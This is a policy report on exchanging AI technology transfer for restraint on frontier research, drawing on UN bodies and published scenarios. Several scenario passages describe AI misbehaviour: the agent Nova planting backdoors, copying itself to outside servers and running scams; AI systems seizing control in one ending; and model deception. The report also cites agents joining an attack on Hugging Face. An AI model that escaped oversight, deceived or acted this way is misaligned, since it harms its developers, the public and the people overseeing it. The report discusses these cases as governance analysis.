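# Sharing AI technology with the Global South under joint limits on frontier research: scenarios, institutions and conditions

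## Who builds frontier AI and who depends on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models can write, program, reason about science and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. Governments and researchers are debating whether states should jointly limit frontier research, meaning the research and training runs that produce systems more capable than any existing one. They are also debating a related question: what countries that build none of these systems should receive, and on what terms.

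Most of those countries belong to the Global South, the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. China counts itself among them, but like the United States it is a developer country, meaning one whose companies build frontier AI. Not every developed country is a developer country, since some rich countries, such as New Zealand, build no frontier models.

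### What a frontier model takes

An AI model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, the developer runs text, code and images through it and repeatedly corrects the numbers until the model predicts well what comes next. Later rounds of training use problems whose answers a program can check, and data generated by other models. Training uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, and so does running the finished model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

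The fullest public account of who has the means to build frontier AI is the preliminary report published in July by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts under a United Nations mandate. The panel names computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs. It says access to existing frontier models is becoming another, because developers use them to build the next ones. By one account the panel cites, AI already writes 75% of developers' new code. If so, countries that wait longer will find it harder to catch up.

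The AI supply chain is most concentrated in chips. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA, in the United States, designs the chips that most AI developers want. At each of these steps, a single firm holds at least 80% of the world market. In high-bandwidth memory, cloud computing and the sale of access to models, the three largest firms in each market together hold over 60%. A country that wants frontier-scale compute cannot realistically reproduce this supply chain, so it has to buy from firms that can refuse to sell. The panel refers to the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute.

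Five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment in 2023, and the panel cites a projection of $770 billion for 2026, about three times what the rest of the world spends combined. Not all of that goes into frontier training, since the same data centres also serve paying customers. But a newcomer has to compete for the same chips and engineers, and it needs a reliable electricity supply and suitable sites before private investors will come. The panel suggests that building AI may now require coalitions of countries that pool capital, compute, energy and talent.

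As a result, AI computing power and model development are concentrated in the United States and China. In 2025, by the panel's figures, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. That 10% includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the Global South's share must be smaller still. In the same year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models.

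The compute count covers only known machines, so it misses any that a company or an army keeps secret. It also assigns each machine to the country where it is located, though its owner or users may be elsewhere. China made about a third of the notable models with 15% of the known compute. Either its developers do more with less, or the count misses some of their machines, or "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Even with these caveats, the other 190 or so countries are weak on both measures.

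Countries that don't build frontier AI can still use it in two main ways. Under hosted access, a customer uses a model over the internet while the owner keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) and can withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and nobody can recall the release. The panel recognizes that open weights appeal to countries worried about dependence, because sensitive data can stay at home and no foreign company can switch the model off. However, users can also remove the safeguards. In both cases, somebody else chose the training data and ran the safety tests, and most governments, including many in advanced economies, lack the staff to check those choices.

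### Three changes that need not come together

One possible future combines tight regulation of frontier research, coordinated transfer of AI technology to poorer countries, and wide sharing of the gains from automation.

Tight regulation would mean that states agree to binding limits on training runs that go beyond existing systems. A limit could be a ceiling in FLOP, a licence that a developer must obtain before a large run, or a halt until developers can show that the next system is safe. Any of these would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. No such international limit exists. The United States, where most of the compute is located, has moved towards voluntary arrangements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government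 up to 30 days' access before a release and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, software, rights and know-how so that the recipient can use, adapt or build the technology. It is *coordinated* when governments agree on who receives what; at present, each company mostly decides for itself what to sell or give away. Benefit-sharing is broader and covers any deliberate effort to widen access to AI's resources, systems or profits across borders, including cash payments. Capacity-building is support for the skills, data, infrastructure and public bodies that a country needs to use and govern AI. Economists call any of these a side payment when a state offers it to make joining an agreement worthwhile for another country.

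Sharing automation gains means sharing the extra income produced when machines take over work and output rises. That income may go to the workers, the firm that bought the system, the foreign company that sold it, or the public through taxes. Access to the technology alone does little to determine who receives it. The panel distinguishes access, which by itself generates no economic value, from adoption, in which organisations build the tool into their work. It places the frictions at the adoption stage, where organisations face high upfront costs, uncertain returns and resistance to change. Diffusion then proceeds unevenly across firms, sectors and countries. How far a country gets depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to turn access to a technology into production and income.

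Each change could happen without the others. States could cap frontier research and share nothing, which would keep today's division between countries that build frontier AI and countries that depend on it in place by law. Or companies could release open-weight models everywhere with no cap on research, which is partly what happens now.

For example, the health ministry of a low-income country might pay for hosted access to an American model that helps nurses decide which patients to refer to hospital.

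A limit on frontier research would affect the ministry indirectly. Its current model could keep working, but better versions would come later or not at all, and the ministry would have had little say in the decision. The limit might also spare it some risks it is poorly equipped to handle, such as attacks on hospital computers by people using a more capable system.

Transfer would let the ministry do more with the model, such as find errors in local languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, researchers found machine translation turning "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A ministry with its own test data and specialists could catch that before a nurse reads it. There is some evidence that local work helps. The panel cites an assistant in one national health app that was right in 93% of first-line triage cases, against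 85% for a comparable foreign product, and studies in Kenya in which similar clinical support, in English, improved patients' outcomes. The evidence from Rwanda, where the tool translated to and from Kinyarwanda, is weaker because the panel reports only that health workers responded well.

Transfer could also change who can shut a model down. With hosted access, the seller can always end the service. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the buyer to have that power in an emergency too. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said in remarks published in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Giving the buyer that power protects against a model that misbehaves, but it does not help a ministry whose supplier has cut off a model that its clinics rely on.

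Suppose an AI tool saves each nurse an hour a day. The health ministry might use that time to see more patients or to employ fewer nurses, and the foreign supplier might raise its fee until much of the saving has left the country. A treaty on frontier research would not by itself determine who receives these gains.

### What the UN bodies can and cannot decide

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two standing bodies on AI through resolution 79/325, the scientific panel and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It limited both to the non-military domain, which excludes much of what the two developer countries compete over.

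The panel, which assesses evidence, is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its members come from all the UN's regions and serve in a personal capacity. In July they warned above all that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. They reported that developers set their own risk thresholds for holding back a model, with no standard evaluation or outside verification, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also said that the divide between countries includes unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it.

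The panel has limited power to act on such findings. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and according to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The mandate also doesn't include setting a limit or ordering a company to open its records, and the panel notes that even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel's remit runs for three years. It also issues briefs on single topics, including one on capacity-building in November. According to the timetable on the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the Dialogue's second session.

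The Dialogue is the forum for governments. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought together all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. In these, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, a split that recurs throughout the subject.

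The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* states that the forum of the same name exists to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions. That purpose gives it no power to adopt binding rules, transfer technology between countries or inspect data centres. Before the Geneva session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce a governance roadmap and attach a common framework for testing frontier models, but this was an outside suggestion. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

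The third venue was a single event, the Special Summit on AI Safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It closed with a call for member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica lists the proposed elements as shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support so that every country can put the rest into practice. Guterres went further and urged states to develop the framework within a year, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

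A separate document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of compute, and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. This was apparently the initiative that the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had launched. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded their initiative, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

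The Bridgetown summit's call is not binding, and governments will decide how much force it has. Guterres, its chief sponsor, leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will inherit the one-year deadline. The call also does not limit frontier research. Its listed elements concern how developers test and oversee models, and a state could accept all of them while its companies trained ever larger systems. Guterres came closer to a limit when he said that the evolution of models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". A day after the summit, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Unlike the other venues, the Council can bind member states, but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

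So a few companies and the two governments that could regulate them still control the most important decisions. Any joint limit would need both governments' consent, and any large transfer would need the cooperation of at least one of them, or of companies in its jurisdiction.

### Four positions

Four broad views compete over what should happen next.

- **Exchange:** developer countries should share AI technology and its benefits with countries that accept, and help to enforce, limits on dangerous research.
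- **Limits first:** states should stop or cap frontier research and learn to verify the cap before they bargain over much else, because an uncontrolled system would harm rich and poor countries alike.
- **Development and an equal say first:** poorer countries need infrastructure, skills and a real vote on the rules, and should not have to earn them by accepting restrictions that others wrote.
- **Markets, alliances and open models:** commercial sales, partnerships among friendly states and open-weight releases will spread AI faster than a global agreement could, and tight limits would slow the progress that everyone hopes to share.

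## Published scenarios of coordination and of rivalry

Each of the four positions depends on assumptions about the future, such as what governments would do after a serious AI accident or how far most countries would trail the leaders in 2030. Several research groups and the British government have written scenarios about such futures. A scenario is a consistent story built from stated assumptions, not a forecast. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for instance, gives no estimate of how likely any of its five stories is. Scenarios are therefore poor evidence that something will happen, but they are more useful for working out what else would have to be true if it did.

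### How a set is made

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has described in unusual detail how it built its AI scenarios. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its researchers listed 25 factors that could change the course of AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would sign a binding agreement restricting the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into types, and ended with five scenarios, each with two endings.

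In 2023, the British office started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It cut these to 13, and experts voted to choose the final five combinations. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

These early choices matter a great deal for poorer countries. None of the factors that the Centre lists concerns technology transfer or the division of income between countries, and it measures job losses only in the United States. Whatever the Global South receives in these scenarios is a detail added later. The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more for policy. It says that the omitted futures are not unlikely, so this set of scenarios is not evidence that open models lead to bad outcomes.

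### The "Diplomacy" story

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre's study, contains the most detailed scenario of coordination, which begins with an accident. Nova, an AI agent made by a fictional American company called FrontierAI, has left hidden backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers with security. In late 2027 a user repeatedly tells Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams. It takes about $140,000 before the company, the US military's Cyber Command and cloud providers shut it down. The sum is small, but the public can understand what happened, whereas alarming research papers a year earlier had hardly reached policymakers.

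The American president asks companies to pause new deployments. In early 2028 governments meet in Washington and pool money for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They announce a Global AI Security Institute in London, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the compute in its new data centres to safety work. Plans for a UN inspection agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), stay vague. Meanwhile, companies go back to building more capable systems.

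The first real restriction comes in 2029. EthosAI, the most cautious American developer, announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists build a biological weapon. It asks Washington and Beijing to ban models above a set level of capability, including models that companies use only internally. The two presidents agree only to bar their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, to improve security at data centres, and to ban open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither halts research at home, because each fears that the other would pull ahead.

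This deal leaves countries that build no frontier AI worse off, because the two developer countries keep improving their systems in private while denying everyone else access to the new ones.

The story then splits. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn in late 2029 to detect when a model is deceiving them, and six months later they have a reliable fix. By late 2031, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries have signed a treaty. Companies may build models up to a capability threshold, which the members review every year and can raise by a supermajority. To get a licence, a company must use standard alignment methods and accept audits and on-site inspections, which the IAEA enforces. It must also pay a fee and a 25% "AI tax", which the treaty divides among member countries according to population and development needs.

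World growth reaches 7% a year in this ending, but unemployment rises where labour protections are weak. Few companies get licences, and people worry about the power of those that do. A country shut out of the treaty tries to steal a model's weights. The theft fails, but investigators discover that somebody has blackmailed two researchers into handing over technical secrets.

In "Unstable Pause", the 2029 deal breaks down. Safety research falls behind, partly because the deal bars companies from releasing models that outside scientists could study. Negotiators discuss chips that would monitor their own use, but nobody can rule out secret chips or bribed inspectors. In 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new American president to reconsider the deal, and the president allows a twelve-month trial of AI research agents in sealed government data centres. China does the same within days,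 and generals on both sides treat the trial as a race.

Poorer countries gain mainly from the tax formula, which gives them money but no weights, chips or training. The amount is hard to estimate because Özcan and colleagues don't specify what the 25% applies to. A company with $200 billion in sales and $40 billion in profit would pay $50 billion if the tax applied to sales and $10 billion if it applied to profit. Governments in the story act because of an accident and then a technical breakthrough, and nothing suggests that smaller countries joined for the revenue or bargained over it. Although "Diplomacy" includes no exchange, it is the closest of these stories to the exchange position.

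### Concentration, take-off and stalemate

The Centre for Future Generations' other scenarios vary who holds the technology and how fast it improves. In "Big AI", from *The future of AI*, the online edition of the study, five American firms dominate, and Chinese firms, short of chips, trail by more than a year. The US government in effect forbids the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In one ending, Europe backs open-weight models and a competitive developer of its own, so users who dislike the American terms can switch. In the other, there is no good substitute, and American firms begin pausing service across the EU when it refuses to loosen its rules. A low-income country with a single supplier would have much less leverage than the EU.

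In "Take-off", companies automate their own research, and a Chinese developer releases the weights of systems that outperform people at most mental work. Very capable technology spreads further than in any of the Centre's other scenarios, yet poorer countries still struggle. Their software firms can't afford the best agents in 2026. By 2029 unemployment jumps in many countries with weak labour protection, and AI-based cyber defence costs too much for many regions. Terrorists use a released model to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and intelligence agencies detect the plot just in time to prevent an epidemic. One ending brings double-digit growth and a basic income in most countries, while in the other AI systems seize control.

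"Arms Race" describes a failed attempt at coordination. In 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI, and India and Britain try to bring the two sides together, but the United States refuses because it couldn't check compliance. In the ending without a war, a nuclear standoff over Taiwan forces a truce. Outside auditors move into the main data centres, and governments restrict commercial AI so heavily that its economic benefits stall. Poorer countries are safer for the moment, but there are almost no economic benefits for them to share.

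Countries in the Global South arguably do better in "A Bright Winter", one ending of the "Plateau" story. AI development hits technical limits with no treaty in place, open models become efficient enough to run on phones, and communities adapt them to local languages.

### Coordination in the other sets

The British scenarios contain much less coordination. The top score for global cooperation describes a world in which rivals compete and militarise AI but agree on shared standards, so even the best case has no cap on frontier research. Only "Augmented Growth" gets that score. In this scenario, dangerous incidents push the EU and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) to set safety standards for the most capable systems. Other countries comply only partly, and suspicion grows that some are cheating. Rich countries that quickly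 adopt AI pull ahead.

"Open Frontier" has the widest access to AI. Chinese open-weight systems become the default outside the United States and Europe, which lowers prices and makes many countries dependent on China. Criminals and hostile states get the same tools, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The scenario scores 5 for distribution and 2 for cooperation, while "Augmented Growth" scores 3 for distribution and 5 for cooperation. None of the five scenarios scores above 3 on both, so the set has no future in which states cooperate closely and AI is widely available. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any action by the British government, and notes that the right intervention could produce better futures. But it lists universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock that officials don't expect.

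*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, presents eight scenarios for who gains power if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The summary republished by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised, the United States gains and everyone else trails. In "The Corked Bottle", the trigger is a large AI malfunction, as in "Diplomacy", but the world responds more strictly by halting AGI development altogether. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office, also concentrates on security, and in both papers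 the Global South is mostly among the countries that trail.

The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, describes another kind of limit in its "Tool AI" pathway. In this scenario, developers keep building powerful systems for particular jobs under human direction but don't build general-purpose autonomous agents. If governments could distinguish the two, a poorer country might receive a very good medical tool without anyone deciding whether it should also have a general-purpose agent.

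### The case that rivalry is safer

Most of these authors treat rivalry between the United States and China as the danger, but the African Futures programme of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research institute, sees something useful in it. In "World@War", the worst of the programme's scenarios to 2050, wars spread, military spending and inequality rise, and African income per head stagnates or falls, so Africa has a stake in a contest it isn't part of. China's economy becomes 60% larger than America's in this scenario, compared with 22% larger in the programme's baseline forecast.

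*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the African Futures and Innovation programme, argues that parity between rival powers may make the world safer. It draws on the history of nuclear weapons, which the United States used when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, neither side used them, and the two eventually built a system of non-proliferation and inspection. The programme puts China about seven months behind the United States in AI, a difference of 2.7% in model performance. It welcomes how small the gap is because any global rules need both powers to accept them.

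I think this is stronger than it first looks.

Two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities can both accept a limit on frontier research without either losing its position. If the gap between them were wide, the leader would have to give up its lead, and the other country its chance to catch up.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests, by contrast, that a large American lead could reduce the pressure to race and leave more time for safety. The two sides disagree about whether leaders bargain or hurry when a rival is close behind. Nuclear history offers some support to both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, but only in 1968, nineteen years after the first Soviet test and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. Deterrence works on governments that might attack deliberately, but it does little about an AI system that its own developer can't control. African Futures and Innovation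 acknowledges that effective rules may come only after a major crisis, when it could be too late. Parity may therefore be necessary for a deal but not sufficient.

The programme also calls for an end to the open release of frontier models, because the owner of a closed model can switch it off, though it acknowledges that open models widen access. An African government would therefore give up the models that no foreign company can withdraw, and the programme offers nothing in return.

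### The stories side by side

| Scenario | Trigger | Parties | Limits on research | Transfer | Sharing of gains | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Licensed Utopia" (Özcan and colleagues) | Rogue agent, then a safety breakthrough | US, China, EU, dozens more | Licences up to a capability threshold | None described | Fees and a 25% tax, divided by population and need | Holds, but power concentrates and an outsider attempts theft |
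| "Unstable Pause" (Özcan and colleagues) | Rogue agent | US and China | None inside companies; ban on releasing stronger models | Less than before | None described | No trusted verification; military rivalry |
| "Multipolar World", an ending of "Arms Race" (Özcan and colleagues) | Nuclear standoff over Taiwan | US and China, with EU and neutral auditors | Pause in some military AI | Commercial use restricted | None described | Possible hidden sites; repeated accusations |
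| "Big AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | Deepfakes and investor pressure | US government and a few US firms | In effect, no open release above 10²⁶ FLOP | Commercial access | Mostly shareholders and skilled workers | Firms can withdraw service |
| "Take-off" (Centre for Future Generations) | Race to automate research | No joint agreement | None | Open weights of very capable models | Basic income in most countries, in one ending | Misuse; in one ending, loss of control |
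| "Augmented Growth" (Government Office for Science) | Dangerous incidents | EU, Five Eyes, other allies | None; shared safety standards | Commercial access and some open weights | Wages rise, but rich adopters pull ahead | Compliance is hard to confirm |
| "Open Frontier" (Government Office for Science) | Cheap, capable open models | US-led and Chinese-led blocs | None | Wide, much of it Chinese | Broad business gains, with new dependence | Attackers outpace defenders |
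| "World@War" (African Futures and Innovation) | Successive wars | No joint agreement | None | None described | African incomes flat or falling | Western alliances break down |

### Missing steps and overtaken dates

"Licensed Utopia" is the only scenario in the table with both a limit on research and a plan for sharing the gains, but it leaves the hardest steps unexplained. Two governments that refused to halt research in 2029 accept foreign inspectors about two years later, and the only explanation is a year of debate. The scenario doesn't explain why American and Chinese politicians would let a supermajority of other countries decide when their companies may advance, or why they would send tax revenue abroad. It also assumes that the safety breakthrough arrives on schedule. The story ends when the money reaches a treasury, long before a clinic or a farm has working AI.

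Several of the scenarios' assumptions are also out of date. In "Plateau", progress stalls by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science cites measurements showing that the length of the software tasks frontier models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the office's own slower scenarios, AI still can't make breakthroughs by itself in 2030. But Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

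The rogue-agent incident also came early. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No binding limit on frontier research has followed, which is still consistent with "Diplomacy", where more than a year passes between Nova's escape and the deal between the United States and China. But in the story Britain, Canada and the United States call the summits, whereas in November 2026 Barbados and the UN did.

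Access to frontier models has become political sooner than in the British scenarios, which describe access that depends on a country's political alignment as a feature of 2030. According to African Futures and Innovation, the US government has already blocked exports of Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, though it later relented for fear of losing its lead over China.

The timetable for a treaty now looks slow too. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. The treaty in "Licensed Utopia" comes four years later. If the forecast is right, governments would have to agree on limits before most of the diplomacy in these stories begins.

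## The case for exchanging technology for restraint

In the published scenarios, poorer countries at best receive money or models without having negotiated for them. Supporters of an exchange want these countries to negotiate dependable access to AI in return for following safety rules. Access might mean chips, hosted models, training for engineers or a share of profits. A country that stopped following the rules would lose that access.

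### Why restraint needs a price

The argument begins with how easily AI development can move between countries. If only some states regulate large training runs, a company that dislikes the rules can look for a state that has none. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Governments may also loosen their own rules to attract capital and talent, as O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace*. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) raise another danger in *International Governance of Civilian AI*: a trained model is a file that somebody can steal and run abroad with much less compute than its training took. Strict laws at home therefore don't protect a country from models trained or run elsewhere.

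But a compute haven needs compute, and most poor countries have very little. Belfield names two large chip importers without effective frontier rules, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. No developer is close to training a frontier model in Malawi, so the case for including it depends on falling costs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. The estimates are several years old, but a slower decline would only postpone the problem.

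Wide membership matters, at least eventually, but a country without frontier companies has little reason to join. It would have to write laws and hire inspectors, and it would enjoy most of the extra safety anyway if everyone else complied. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes this as a collective action problem, and adds that some states may stay out because they fear the rules would hold back their own young AI industries.

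Access is supposed to change that calculation. In simplified form, a government gains from joining if

A + S > C + F

where A is the value of the access it gets only as a member, S is the safety that its own membership adds, C is the cost of complying, and F is whatever it gives up, such as the chance to attract lightly regulated data centres. For a small country S is close to zero, so A has to cover nearly everything. Suppose C and F come to $20 million a year and membership brings AI services worth $50 million. If the country could buy or download $40 million worth of those services anyway, A is only $10 million, and it does better by staying out. An exchange works only with things that a country can't easily get elsewhere.

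Sharing might also make a race less intense. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a country sure of receiving part of the gains has less reason to pursue a risky project of its own. They also cite modelling work which suggests that sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because a country that had been too far behind to compete may decide that it now has a chance. Sharing money or finished services would therefore probably reduce racing more than sharing training methods or model weights.

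### Motives that pull apart

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the reasons for sharing AI's benefits into three groups. The economic reasons are to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries and to make sure workers who lose their jobs to automation benefit from it too. The second group concerns self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. The third group is geopolitical, since a developer country might share AI to win allies and customers, calm a race, spread defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, or persuade other states to adopt safety standards.

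The case for the exchange rests mainly on the last of these aims, restraint, which can conflict with the others. Enforcing restraint requires a willingness to withhold a diagnostic tool from a poor country that refuses the rules, even though someone who wants growth would send it wherever patients need it. Conditions can also undermine self-determination. If a country receives chips on the condition that it never trains a competing model, or that it uses only the supplier's cloud, it may end up less able to build anything of its own.

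Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications in areas such as health and farming, which carry fewer dangers. Neither requires a bargain. Infrastructure might help a later bargain, since access to AI is worth more in a country with reliable electricity and internet. Giving applications away makes a bargain harder to reach, because it leaves the developer countries with less to offer.

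A group convened at Oxford has tried to combine sharing and safety in a single scheme. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer and capacity-building
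- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, meaning measures that stop these from spreading.

They also set out what countries of the "Global Majority", their term for roughly what others call the Global South, need in place before they can benefit. Because non-proliferation is a pillar of the framework, its definition of sharing includes safety, whereas Dennis and colleagues treat safety as one possible motive among several. A government that accepted the whole framework could not take the technology and ignore the safeguards. But non-proliferation governs who else gets a dangerous capability. It doesn't by itself stop countries that already have one from building something stronger, so such a framework would still need a separate limit on frontier research.

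### Five objections

Dennis and colleagues list five reasons benefit-sharing might fail or do harm. It may be redundant, intractable or risky. Geopolitics may also constrain it, and strong states may use it to coerce weak ones.

Markets already spread a good deal of AI. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Cost was still a barrier for some users. Moderate use of one advanced hosted model cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those prices are old, and hosted models were getting cheaper, so the stronger argument for an agreement is that it could protect a country against a supplier that raises its price or withdraws its service. A promise of ordinary access to a chatbot would persuade almost no government to change its laws, which narrows what the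 exchange can usefully offer.

Critics who call the exchange intractable can point to the history of foreign aid. The UN asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, exceeded that target. AI is also hard to share, because data is of little use without compute, both are of little use without engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Supporters can answer that donors get little in return for ordinary aid, whereas an exchange would give them safety rules that other governments enforce. Governments have not yet funded AI sharing on a scale that suggests they accept this argument. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million in 2024, an amount the five largest American technology investors would spend in about 70 minutes at the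 rate projected for 2026.

Sharing can also increase the dangers that the rules are meant to reduce. More people could misuse powerful systems, and more developers could start competing and test their systems less thoroughly. O'Keefe adds a problem specific to an exchange: a country could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The usual reply is to share in forms that the supplier can monitor and withdraw, such as hosted access. This reduces the risk, but it also lets Washington or Beijing switch off a recipient's model for any reason, not only when the recipient cheats.

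Rivalry between the United States and China limits what either will share. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also see the rivalry as a major influence on how AI's benefits spread. A more hopeful view is that rivals compete for partners and so have a reason to be generous. O'Keefe wants an American offer partly as an alternative to China's development programmes.

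A country with two potential suppliers can choose the one that asks for less. O'Keefe concedes that an American-led agreement may have to compete with Chinese offers of technology on looser terms. Such competition increases the supply of technology but reduces the restraint that each supplier can demand in return. This is a serious weakness in any version of the exchange that only one of the two developer countries supports.

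Coercion is the hardest objection to answer, because an exchange depends on the power to withhold technology. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a powerful state could abuse that power. It could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction for countries that sign an agreement serving its own interests. It could also wait until a country's public services depend on a model, then threaten to withdraw the model unless the country changes an unrelated policy.

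The United States came close to running a scheme of conditional access by itself. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a rule that would have regulated sales of the most powerful AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. A few close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, would have been unable to buy, and a large middle group would have fallen in between. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration had already signalled that it would replace it with something simpler. A government in the middle group that had planned its data centres around the original terms would have had to start again within months.

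Supporters have two replies. Belfield argues that chip controls already exist and have support from both American parties, so a treaty would at least give excluded countries a way to earn access. This is a good answer for a country under embargo, but a much weaker one for a country that can buy chips now and would need a certificate under the treaty. O'Keefe argues that countries likely to receive benefits should be "in the driver's seat" in saying which benefits would make the agreement attractive, and should help shape the whole package from the beginning. That would make the bargain fairer, though it can't remove the imbalance between a country that makes frontier AI and one that needs it.

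### Who would deliver, certify and withhold

The main institutional designs handle different parts of the exchange, and a working version would probably borrow from several.

Ho and colleagues focus on how to deliver the technology. They propose four institutions, including a scientific commission, whose role the UN's scientific panel now partly fills, and the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies. The Collaborative would use pooled money from member states and development programmes to buy access from frontier developers or pay them to build systems that suit poorer users. It would also set affordable prices, train people, and work with local businesses and governments. The closest model is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries.

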